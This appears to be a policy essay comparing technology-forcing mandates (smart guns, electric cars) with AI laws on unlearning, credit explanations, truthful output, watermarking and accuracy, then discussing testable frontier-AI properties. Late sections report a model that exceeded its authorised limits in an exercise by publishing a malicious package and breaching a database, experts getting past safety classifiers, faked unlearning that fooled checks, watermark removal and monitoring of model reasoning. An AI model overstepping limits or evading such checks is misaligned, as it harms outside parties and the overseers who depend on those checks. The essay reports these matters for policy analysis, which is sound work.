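But the company needed a dealer, and dealers earn their living from ordinary handguns. A shop in another state that stocked one smart gun could trigger a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey, and many of its customers would blame the shop. In 2014 a Maryland gun shop announced that it would sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that worked only near a special watch. It backed out within about a day, after angry callers threatened the owner. A California shop that had displayed the same gun denied any connection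 to it.

Later that year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 did not count as a smart gun under the law, because anybody could fire it if the watch was within about 10 inches, even if the owner was wearing it. In 2017 a hacker showed that some cheap magnets could defeat the lock. The pistol that dealers were afraid to stock was not yet a very good smart gun, and the law might have been harmless if everyone had known this beforehand.

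Loretta Weinberg, one of the sponsors of New Jersey's smart gun law, came to believe that it was keeping smart guns off the market. Governor Chris Christie blocked an attempt to replace it in 2016, but his successor signed a new law in July 2019. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, by Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, notes that the state never implemented the original law in the 16 years it was in force.

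The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) repealed the future ban and set up a commission to approve smart guns. Within 60 days of the first approval, every gun shop in the state must offer at least one approved model, put up a sign explaining its features and take orders for the others. Shops can keep selling ordinary guns. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500, and a third can lead to a six-month suspension of the dealer's licence.

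The commission did not begin meeting until 2022, according to the gun-rights group NRA-ILA (2023). *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, 2023) announced the commission's performance standards in July 2023, four years after the law passed.

Even the milder trigger has discouraged a manufacturer. Kai Kloepfer, the head of the smart-gun company Biofire, opposes all mandates and said he would not submit his gun to New Jersey's regulators (Biometric Update, *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre orders*). But the 2019 law lets a manufacturer "or other entity" apply, so a campaign group could in principle buy a Biofire gun and pay for the tests.

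### Was the law really the problem?

A few smart guns are now on sale. Maryland State Police (2026) counted three models available as of June 2026, of which Maryland had approved one, the Biofire. The Biofire is also on the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Approved Firearms Roster* (2026). According to Police1's *RFID firearms*, a sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, uses another company's radio-tag gun when deputies transport prisoners, so that a prisoner who grabs the weapon cannot fire it.

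The first of the new guns reached customers about five years after New Jersey dropped its ban. That fits the theory that the ban had delayed them, but fingerprint sensors and small computers had also become much cheaper and better, largely because of smartphones.

Weak demand is another obstacle. In a Johns Hopkins survey cited in Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*, 79 percent of gun owners thought dealers should be able to offer smart guns alongside ordinary ones, but only 18 percent said they were likely to buy one given the extra cost. Seventy percent worried about whether it would work when they needed it. That worry is reasonable for people who keep a gun for self-defence, because a sensor can fail to recognise a wet finger.

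Gun owners were also hostile to smart guns before the law passed. In 2000 Smith & Wesson promised the federal government that it would develop them, among other concessions, and a boycott badly damaged its sales. New Jersey's law probably made this hostility worse by confirming the fear that a voluntary product would become compulsory. But smart guns would have been difficult to sell even without the law, and nobody can say how many years it delayed them.

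### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-powered cars. These had to make up 2 percent of the cars the companies offered in California in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. General Motors had shown a promising electric prototype that January, so the idea did not seem absurd.

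General Motors delivered the EV1, the production version of its prototype, to the first customers in late 1996. The car's weak point was its lead-acid batteries, the kind that start an ordinary car, and it usually went less than 100 miles on a charge. Several other carmakers also built electric models, but the cars were expensive, and together the companies put only a few thousand on California's roads.

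In 1995 an expert panel told the board that better batteries would not be ready for commercial use until around 2000 or 2001. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent quota for 2003. In return, the companies agreed to put up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on the road as a demonstration, and to sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide sooner than federal law required.

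Carmakers and dealers sued over the 2003 quota, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and the board rewrote it so that companies could comply largely with hybrids and a small number of hydrogen cars. General Motors took back its EV1s, which it had only leased, and crushed most of them.

Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, says the quota led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. He argues that an expensive requirement leads to innovation only if at least some companies see a promising way to cut the cost. Toyota saw one in the hybrid, which needs a much smaller battery, and began selling the Prius in 1997.

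### Who made batteries cheap?

Electric cars became practical because of the lithium-ion battery, which stores far more energy for its weight than a lead-acid one. According to surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $115 in 2024. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost more than $60,000 in 2010 and about $6,900 in 2024.

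Makers of consumer electronics paid for the early development. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for use in video cameras. A laptop needs about a twentieth of a kilowatt-hour, so at $1,000 per kilowatt-hour its battery would cost about $50, which buyers would readily pay for a lighter computer. Ashford described this kind of niche. Tesla's first car, launched in 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 cells of the type used in laptops.

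Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Jessika Trancik studied why the cost of lithium-ion cells fell between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. They attributed more than half of the fall to research and development and about 30 percent to larger-scale production. Carmakers bought few of these batteries for most of that period, so California's quota cannot explain much of the increase in scale.

The quota may have encouraged some of the research. In 1991 the three big American carmakers and the federal government set up a consortium to develop better batteries, partly because of the coming quota. But the consortium's clearest early success was with nickel-metal hydride, a different type of battery that became common in hybrids.

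Chinese industrial policy mattered more in the 2010s. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that China spent about $230 billion supporting electric vehicles from 2009 to 2023, including subsidies for buyers and tax exemptions. For several years the subsidies favoured cars with batteries from approved, mostly Chinese, suppliers. By 2024 Chinese factories made more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and their scale helped lower the price.

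California still had some influence. Under the revised rules, a company that sold more electric cars than required could sell credits to companies that sold too few. Tesla's first quarterly profit, about $11 million in the first quarter of 2013, depended on about $68 million from these credits. China borrowed from California's design for its own electric car quota, which took effect in 2019.

The quota therefore probably did more good after California had weakened it and batteries had improved. It gave electric carmakers income when they had cars worth selling. Consumer electronics and Chinese subsidies probably contributed much more than the quota to the fall in battery prices, but nobody can calculate exact shares, because each made the others more effective. Tesla, for instance, needed laptop batteries and then became a large battery customer itself.

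Electric cars and plug-in hybrids reached 10 percent of California's new-car sales in 2021, 18 years after the original deadline, and about a quarter by 2024. California has since adopted a rule requiring all new cars to be electric or plug-in hybrid by 2035. Congress voted in 2025 to revoke the federal permission the state needed, and California has challenged that vote in court.

### Comparing the four failures

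The table compares how the four mandates failed and how officials might have found the problem sooner.

| Mandate | Why it failed | Who bore the cost | What officials could have done first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck antilock | The equipment was unreliable | Truck owners, and anyone sharing the road with them | Run a large trial on trucks in ordinary use |
| Cellulosic biofuel | Nobody could supply the fuel | Investors in failed plants and, to a small extent, refiners | Wait for one full-sized plant to work before fixing volumes |
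| Smart guns | The first sale would have led to a ban on other guns | Smart-gun makers and people who wanted to buy from them | Ask dealers whether they would stock the gun |
| Electric cars | Batteries cost too much | Carmakers, and the board's credibility | Compare battery costs with what drivers would pay |

Unreliable equipment was the most dangerous of these problems. When the fuel was unavailable, drivers kept using gasoline, and when electric cars cost too much, people bought ordinary ones. They missed the benefit legislators had hoped for, but they were no worse off than before. Truck drivers, however, got brakes that could make an emergency stop more dangerous. A regulator should therefore want stronger evidence before requiring a safety device whose failure would leave people in more danger than having no device.

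A waiver can limit the damage when supply is unavailable or too expensive. The biofuel law had one from the start, and refiners lost little. California had to negotiate its retreat, which made its next deadline less credible to carmakers. But waivers that are easy to get remove the pressure to invest, so a regulator who expects to need them might do better to openly offer a subsidy or a guaranteed price.

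More time would not have fixed the smart-gun law, because every year dealers had the same reason to refuse the gun. Legislators needed to reward the first sale, for example by paying the dealer or ordering smart guns for the state's police. New Jersey instead exempted the police, and many gun owners concluded that officers did not trust the technology either.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

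People remember these mandates because they went wrong, just as they remember the catalytic converter because it worked. When companies meet a rule on time and with little trouble, few people sue over it or write its history. So we can't tell from famous cases how often technology-forcing fails.

Suppose 20 out of 100 mandates fail, and writers are five times as likely to discuss a failure as a quiet success. Failures would then make up about 56 percent of the cases readers see. If writers preferred dramatic successes, the same 100 mandates would appear to have an excellent record.

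The cases also have no control group. The 1975 brake rule applied nationwide, so researchers cannot compare the results with a part of the United States that never had it. Europe is a possible substitute, but it had different trucks, roads and suppliers. New Jersey's law is even harder to study. Researchers often compare a state that passed a law with states that did not, but a sale in any state could start the countdown under New Jersey's law, so the law affected dealers everywhere.

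The verdict also depends on when it is made. California's quota seemed a complete failure in 2003, but ten years later it was helping to keep Tesla in business. Someone judging antilock brakes in 1998 would have reached a very different conclusion than in 1978, even though the original rule had not survived.

Attempts to draw general lessons have similar problems. Hart lists 12 conditions that make an innovative response more likely, such as credible enforcement, competition and spare money for research. The conditions are sensible, and he says that none of them guarantees success. But even if each were simply present or absent, there would be 4,096 combinations, far more than the number of mandates anyone has studied closely. With so many conditions, a writer can nearly always find one that explains a failure afterwards.

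A better study would start with every technology-forcing rule that one agency issued over several decades and define success before looking at the results. It still could not show what would have happened without the rules, but it would give rules that succeeded with little notice as much weight as those that led to lawsuits.

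## AI laws that asked for properties before the techniques existed

AI laws are too few and too recent for a study like that. But five legal demands are old enough to compare with the 1970 exhaust limits, and each required something that the AI systems of the time, or those that soon replaced them, could not do reliably. They concern deleting personal data, explaining credit refusals, telling the truth, marking generated content, and being accurate in high-risk uses.

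### Erasing a person from a trained model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent. As *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) notes, a company has one month to act on a request. That is enough time to delete a row from a database. The regulation doesn't mention trained models, but in December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said jointly that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. They added that if a company had used the data unlawfully, an authority could order it to erase the model itself.

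A person's data cannot be deleted from a trained model like a row from a database, because each training example slightly changes many of the model's weights, and later changes build on earlier ones. When legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016, the only sure way to remove someone's data from most models was to delete the record and retrain from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang had introduced the term "machine unlearning" the year before, but their method worked only for models that learn from running totals, where one person's contribution can be subtracted.

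Later researchers tried to reduce the computation that retraining takes. In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA. A company splits its data into, say, 10 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by majority vote. When someone asks for erasure, the company retrains only the model that used that person's data, which takes about a tenth of the computation. This is exact unlearning, because the new model was never trained on the erased data. But 20 requests spread at random would affect almost nine of the 10 parts on average. The developer of a large language model would also have to replace one strong model with 10 weaker ones.

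Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the existing model. A common method reverses ordinary training on the data to be forgotten, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, and continues ordinary training on other data so that the model stays useful. This takes much less computing than retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is forgotten. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models treated with methods of this kind and found that they retained about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent, which showed that much of the information was still in the models.

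Checking whether a company has erased the data is even harder. According to *SMS* (2025), a proper check must detect the data's influence before unlearning, find none afterwards and leave the model as useful as before. In one approach, users plant a distinctive mark in their data and see whether the model still reacts to it, but few people would have thought to mark their photographs before a company collected them. *SMS* also argues that existing checks fail for approximate unlearning and for genuine, unaltered data.

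Most practical checks also rely on the model's answers, which the company controls. If an inspector looks for unusual confidence about people in the training data, the company could make the model report less confidence about one person and change nothing else. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built an attack of this general kind in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, and it got past the checks about 97 percent of the time. They propose comparing the internal workings of the original model and the supposedly unlearned one. Their check was right in 95 to 99 percent of cases and rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes. However, the inspector needs internal access to both models, and a company that knew how the check worked might design a better fake.

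European authorities have not insisted on compliance. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and allowed it back a month later, after OpenAI agreed to let people request the erasure of inaccurate information. OpenAI said that correcting the errors was technically impossible for the time being. The following year, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI had said it could hide the date only by blocking other information about him too, and such blocking does not remove anything from the model's weights.

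In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier to justify training AI on personal data. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, sees this as part of a wider turn towards economic growth. The proposal would affect whether companies may use the data, but would not help anyone remove it from a trained model. The GDPR has encouraged much research on unlearning, but developers of large models still have no cheap method that outsiders can verify. Without a trustworthy check, a claim to have complied "remains unsubstantiated" (*Towards Reliable Forgetting*, 2025).

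### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations have required American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. Giving specific reasons was easy at first, because lenders used scorecards that gave points for each fact about an applicant, and a clerk could see where the applicant had lost the most points.

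Machine learning made it harder for lenders to explain why they denied credit, because a complex model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that nobody can follow. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the law requiring these explanations, said that a lender was breaking the law if it could not give accurate reasons because it did not understand its own model. In practice, lenders had to find a way to explain complex models or avoid using them.

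One solution is to constrain the model so that anyone can read the reasons for a decision directly from it. In this invented example, an applicant needs 70 out of 90 points.

| Factor | Best possible result | Applicant's result | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | None (40 points) | One (25 points) | 15 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30 percent (30 points) | 80 percent (6 points) | 24 |
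| Length of credit history | Over 10 years (20 points) | 4 years (12 points) | 8 |

The applicant scores 43. The main reason for the refusal is heavy use of existing credit, followed by the missed payment.

The reasons are clear because the model adds up the factors separately, so every lost point belongs to one factor. Suppose it instead took off 20 points only from people with both heavy credit use and a short history. Fixing either problem would restore all 20 points, so neither is the reason on its own. SHAP, a popular explanation tool, would typically assign 10 points to each, but that split is a convention and not part of the model's calculation.

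Lenders can also impose a monotonic constraint, which requires each factor to move the score in only one direction. Without it, a model might learn from a few unusual customers that people with three missed payments repay more often than people with two, and give them more points. An applicant with two missed payments would then receive a letter listing missed payments as a reason for the decision, even though a third would have raised the score.

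These constraints stop a model from using some real patterns, but the loss of accuracy can be small. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain decisions on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. A Duke University team that included Cynthia Rudin entered a model that people could read in full, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with. A bank with millions of records might lose more accuracy. The credit bureau Equifax has built neural networks with monotonic constraints, and common machine-learning software now offers them as an option.

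The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025 under new leadership, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and its regulations. States can act too. Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement that year with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included inadequate refusal notices.

The legal requirement succeeded in this narrow case because a credit model has one task and a limited number of inputs. Wang and colleagues mention a New Mexico bill that would have required developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's output, including generated content. A lender can list such factors for a credit score, but nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot's essay.

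### China's rule on truthful output

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate" and made companies responsible for the truth of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent it from doing so again.

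No company could have complied. A language model learns to produce likely text, and a false statement can be as likely as a true one. Developers could reduce errors, for example by having the model look up documents before answering, but they couldn't eliminate them or test every answer a model might give.

The final rules, published that July, required companies to take effective measures to "improve the accuracy and reliability" of generated content. They required companies to improve their training data rather than guarantee its truth, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted AI that companies did not offer to the public. The technical problem probably influenced these changes, and economic policy may have too. Seven agencies, including the state planning commission, issued the final version, which added passages on promoting AI.

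Chinese officials then adopted requirements that were easier to test. Under a February 2024 standard, companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions, draw a sample of at least 1,000 and get acceptable answers to 90 percent of the sample. Most of the risks the standard lists involve illegal, discriminatory or politically forbidden content, and accuracy matters mainly for specialised services such as medical advice. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services, few if any of which could have been registered under a literal reading of the April draft.

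Models have become more truthful since then, but the draft contributed little to this, because users everywhere want correct answers. OpenAI reported in 2025 that one of its older models, o4-mini, answered almost every question in a test of obscure facts and got 75 percent wrong. A newer model got 26 percent wrong, mainly because it declined to answer about half the questions, and it gave slightly fewer correct answers than o4-mini. A law that counted only false statements would therefore favor a model that answered very few questions.

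### Marking generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires generated images, audio, video and text to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. These qualifications give companies leeway that the 1970 exhaust limits did not.

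Since September 2025, China has required companies to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for these labels. California's law applies to services with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Companies must offer a free tool that detects content generated by their own AI.

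When these laws passed, marking techniques existed but were unreliable, rather like catalytic converters in 1970. Anyone can remove metadata, and many social media sites do so automatically. Text was harder to mark because the metadata stays in the file when someone copies the text. Google had begun watermarking text from its Gemini model in 2024, and OpenAI had built a text watermark but chosen not to release it.

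### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several equally good choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it in a way that looks random to anyone without the key.

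Anthropic uses a version of Google's method, SynthID-Text. In its simplest form, the model draws two candidates for the next word. The key gives every possible word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin, and the model keeps the candidate with the higher score. If both draws produce the same word, it has a one-in-two chance of scoring 1. If they produce different words, the chance that at least one scores 1 is three in four. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the overall chance as

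1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the probability that two draws produce the same word. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and nothing else is possible, C is 0.5 and the chance is 62.5 percent. After "2 + 2 =", C is almost 1 and the chance is close to the 50 percent found in unmarked text.

The detector uses the key to add up the scores. In a passage with 400 choices like the one about the weather, it should count about 250 scores of one, compared with about 200 in unmarked text. Chance typically shifts that total by only about 10, so the evidence is very strong. With 40 choices, it should count about 25 instead of 20, but about 8 percent of unmarked passages would score that high by chance. Real systems repeat the contest between candidates several times to strengthen the signal, but real text contains many words that the model could hardly have changed, which weakens it.

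Editing weakens the mark quickly, because each score depends on the word and usually on the four words before it. If someone replaces 20 percent of the words at random, only about 33 percent of the scores (0.8⁵) remain intact. The total in the 400-word example falls from 250 to about 216, which about 6 percent of unmarked passages would reach by chance. Detecting the mark with the same confidence as before would require a passage about nine times as long.

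Asking another model to rephrase the text weakens the mark much further, and translation can remove it. Delbianco and colleagues cite a proof that no watermark can survive every attack without reducing the quality of the text, if the attacker can produce small rewrites and judge whether each is as good as the original. The attacker keeps rewriting until the text has changed enough to lose the mark.

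*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of the SynthID-Text watermark on two models that anyone can download. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked text, the detector caught 39 percent of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent of those of 400 tokens. It did little better than chance on computer code. The watermark had no measurable effect on prose quality. On programming problems, one model's success rate fell by about three percentage points and the other's did not fall.

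Their detector used a simple average, and a more sophisticated detector might do better. Still, the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, asks companies to watermark text longer than 200 tokens. A company can do this and still have a detector that misses many of the shorter passages the code covers.

### Do companies comply?

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 popular image generators before the EU duty applied. Nineteen used machine-readable marks, but five of these marked only some of their images. Nine added a visible label, which five of them let users remove, in some cases for a fee. Eight of the 10 companies that ran their own models marked their images, but the marks often disappeared when other companies built products on those models. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that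 the larger companies had their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping generated pictures out of their training data.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market. Anthropic said it was adding its text watermark to comply with the Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it to Europe. By 18 November, 266 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code of practice (European Commission, 2026).

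Signing has not always led to a working product. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 13 large providers with the human-rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no public detection tool, even though California's law already required services with a million users to offer one. Of the tools that were available, only one recognised every test image made by its company's own generator.

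Social media platforms often fail to pass the information on to the public. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites another test from earlier in the year, in which Indicator uploaded AI-generated content to five platforms. YouTube labelled about half of it, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14 percent. Most of the platforms' promises to label such content were voluntary then. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results showed such commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

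Text watermarks are also hard for anyone outside the company to check. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company may switch the watermark off where words are highly predictable, and need not say how often it does so. Anthropic's detector is so far open only to selected users. The code of practice sensibly allows such restrictions where results could mislead people. For example, a school that ran a detector with a 1 percent error rate on 1,000 essays that students had written themselves would wrongly flag about 10. But a watermark does little to help readers recognise AI-generated text if most of them cannot check for it.

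Companies that ignore Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. After four months, it is too early to judge enforcement, but the law has already changed what companies do. A technique that OpenAI had left unused in 2024 became standard for new Claude models two years later. Similarly, carmakers in California installed equipment they already had in 1966 because the law required it.

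### Accuracy in high-risk systems

The AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust system keeps working despite errors, unusual inputs or deliberate attacks.

Legislators did not define the appropriate level in the Act, leaving that mainly to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the EU formally recognises. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on 10 topics, with an original deadline of April 2025.

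CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline. In October 2025 they adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" that let them skip a final vote on a draft that had already won approval (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) did not go out for comment until May 2026. The cybersecurity draft reached the same stage that month and is due for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. A standard on quality management took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a company organises its work, so it is closer to a process requirement than to a minimum level of accuracy.

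The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. Six days before the first date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed both. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to the "delayed preparation of standards".

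Measuring accuracy is fairly straightforward for a system with a single purpose, so it explains little of the delay. Agreeing on what counts as good enough is harder. If only 10 percent of borrowers default, for example, a lending model that correctly predicts the outcome of 90 percent of loans is no more accurate than one that approves everyone. A useful standard has to specify which mistakes matter and how many are acceptable. Yoo argues that it should compare AI with what would happen without it, so a recruitment system would be judged against human recruiters rather than perfection.

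Robustness is a harder technical problem. Researchers can prove that some image classifiers will give the same answer if an attacker changes a picture by less than a set amount, but that amount is usually tiny. A hospital can learn little from such a proof about whether a system will still work with a new scanner.

Politics also played a part. Yoo discusses the postponement alongside a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation for Europe's weak productivity and criticised the AI Act in particular. The late standards gave legislators a good reason to wait, but some also wanted lighter rules. The published explanations are not enough to determine which motive mattered more.

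The new deadlines are at least fixed. The Commission had first proposed a countdown that would start when it judged that standards and other support were ready, with the same dates as the latest possible deadlines. Industry experts help write the standards, so companies that wanted more time would have had a reason to work slowly. New Jersey's smart-gun law had a similar weakness, because its deadline depended on a sale that dealers wanted to avoid.

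The Act still gives companies a reason to hurry products to market. A system already on sale when the rules begin generally doesn't have to meet them until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with a mediocre recruitment tool may therefore want to sell it before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards.

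### Which demands produced usable techniques?

The table compares the five demands.

| Demand | State of the technique when regulators acted | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erase personal data | Retraining from scratch for most models | Much research, but no cheap and verifiable method for large models |
| Explain credit refusals | Easy for scorecards, hard for complex models | Usable constrained models |
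| Generate only truthful content | Impossible to guarantee | A weaker rule within three months |
| Mark generated content | Working but easy to remove | Wide adoption of imperfect marks |
| Make high-risk systems accurate and robust | Accuracy measurable but no agreed level; robustness unsolved | A postponement of 12 to 16 months |

None of these laws produced an equivalent of the three-way catalyst, a new device that solved the problem and that every company then installed. The credit rule came closest. Unlike companies covered by the other laws, lenders could always go back to a simpler model that still did the job, so regulators could require lenders to give reasons without threatening the supply of credit. Developers of large language models have no such alternative if a regulator requires provable erasure or perfect truthfulness.

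Much of the remaining difference from cars comes from how hard compliance is to measure. The EPA could put a car on a test stand and measure its exhaust without relying on the manufacturer. An inspector currently needs access from a company to check whether it has erased somebody's data or how often it watermarks text. The reasons a lender gives for a credit decision are easier to check, because a regulator with the lender's model can recalculate the score.

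The laws' effect on research is harder to judge. Papers on unlearning often cite the GDPR, just as patents on exhaust controls followed the Clean Air Act, but developers also want unlearning so they can remove copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge from their models. Research on text watermarking began before the EU had agreed on its marking duty, partly because of worries about cheating and spam. There is stronger evidence that law increased the use of these techniques, since Anthropic cited the EU's AI Act as its reason for adopting a watermark.

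The postponed European rules may still turn out like the exhaust limits that Congress delayed in 1977, most of which carmakers met at the later date. That depends on whether the standards for accuracy and robustness set levels that an independent tester can check, so that companies know what they have to achieve by December 2027. If the standards mainly require each company to choose and document its own level, a company could comply without making its system any more accurate.

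## What could be required of frontier AI now, and whether it can be tested

Europe's accuracy rules cover AI with a stated purpose, such as sorting job applications. The bills of 2026 require general-purpose models to have properties that are harder to test than accuracy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) listed reliable evaluations, verification of a model's properties, prevention of model theft and verifiable audits among the unsolved problems. Since then, developers have become much better at blocking dangerous requests, but the reasoning of at least one leading model has become harder to monitor.

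| Property | Best technique in 2026 | Latest measured result | Available test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Strict access rules and limits on how fast data can leave | Few published figures | Hired attackers try to steal the weights |
| Refuse dangerous requests | Separate AI systems that screen questions and answers | Experts still get through, but need hours instead of minutes (2025) | Time how long experts need, and count harmless requests refused |
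| Stay within authorised tasks | Training, isolation and monitors that block actions | Severe violations in about 30 percent of runs of one difficult exercise, down from 80 percent | Simulated tasks that tempt the model to exceed its limits |
| Shut down on command | Company control of every server that runs the model | Few published drills | A timed drill |
| Show readable reasoning | Monitors that read what the model writes before it acts | A substantial decrease in OpenAI's newest model | Check whether monitors catch known misbehaviour |
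| Not resist human control | Training, monitoring and study of the model's internal activity | No reliable measure outside simulated tests | Simulated conflicts between a task and an order to stop |

### Theft and dangerous requests

Model weights are files, so protecting them is mostly ordinary computer security. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of protection, from stopping amateur hackers to stopping the most capable governments, and expected the top level to take years of further work. Companies can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy it, which gives the company time to notice.

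A company can test how well it protects its model weights by hiring people to try to steal them. If they fail, the company learns only that those people failed with the time and money they had. A foreign intelligence service may have more of both, and may also recruit an employee. Detailed results could help a thief, so companies have good reason not to publish them, and a regulator would need confidential access.

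The best safeguard against dangerous requests is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that screens questions and answers and blocks dangerous ones. In early 2025 Anthropic tested one on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past its safeguards. The classifier cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised refusals of harmless requests by less than half a percentage point.

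This protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Measuring how long an expert needs to get past the safeguards is more useful. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested. For requests about biological weapons, however, the time they needed had risen from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A law could set a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand an expert. But these classifiers run on the company's own computers, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

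### Staying within authorised tasks

The most detailed evidence on this property comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. A partner company had built the exercises, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet although the instructions said they were not. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

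Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that a model might do this. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. In one it has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. These figures suggest that the newer models are better but not yet reliable. They do not predict behavior in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

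Blocking a forbidden action may be easier than training a model never to attempt it. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such attempts, and that classifiers it already ships with another model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These are the company's own results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

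Even finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic's first search produced about 141,000 relevant transcripts but missed those containing the fourth incident. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them and found no other case as serious. An outside inspector who saw only the records a company chose to hand over would be very unlikely to do better.

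### Turning a model off

A law that requires an off switch could mean that the company must be able to cut a model's power. It could also mean that the model must not act to prevent this. A company can demonstrate that it can cut the power by holding a drill in which it stops every copy of the model, on its own and rented servers, while an inspector times it. The drill would also show whether the company knows where all the copies are and what happens to customers who depend on them. The company could not stop stolen or downloaded copies this way.

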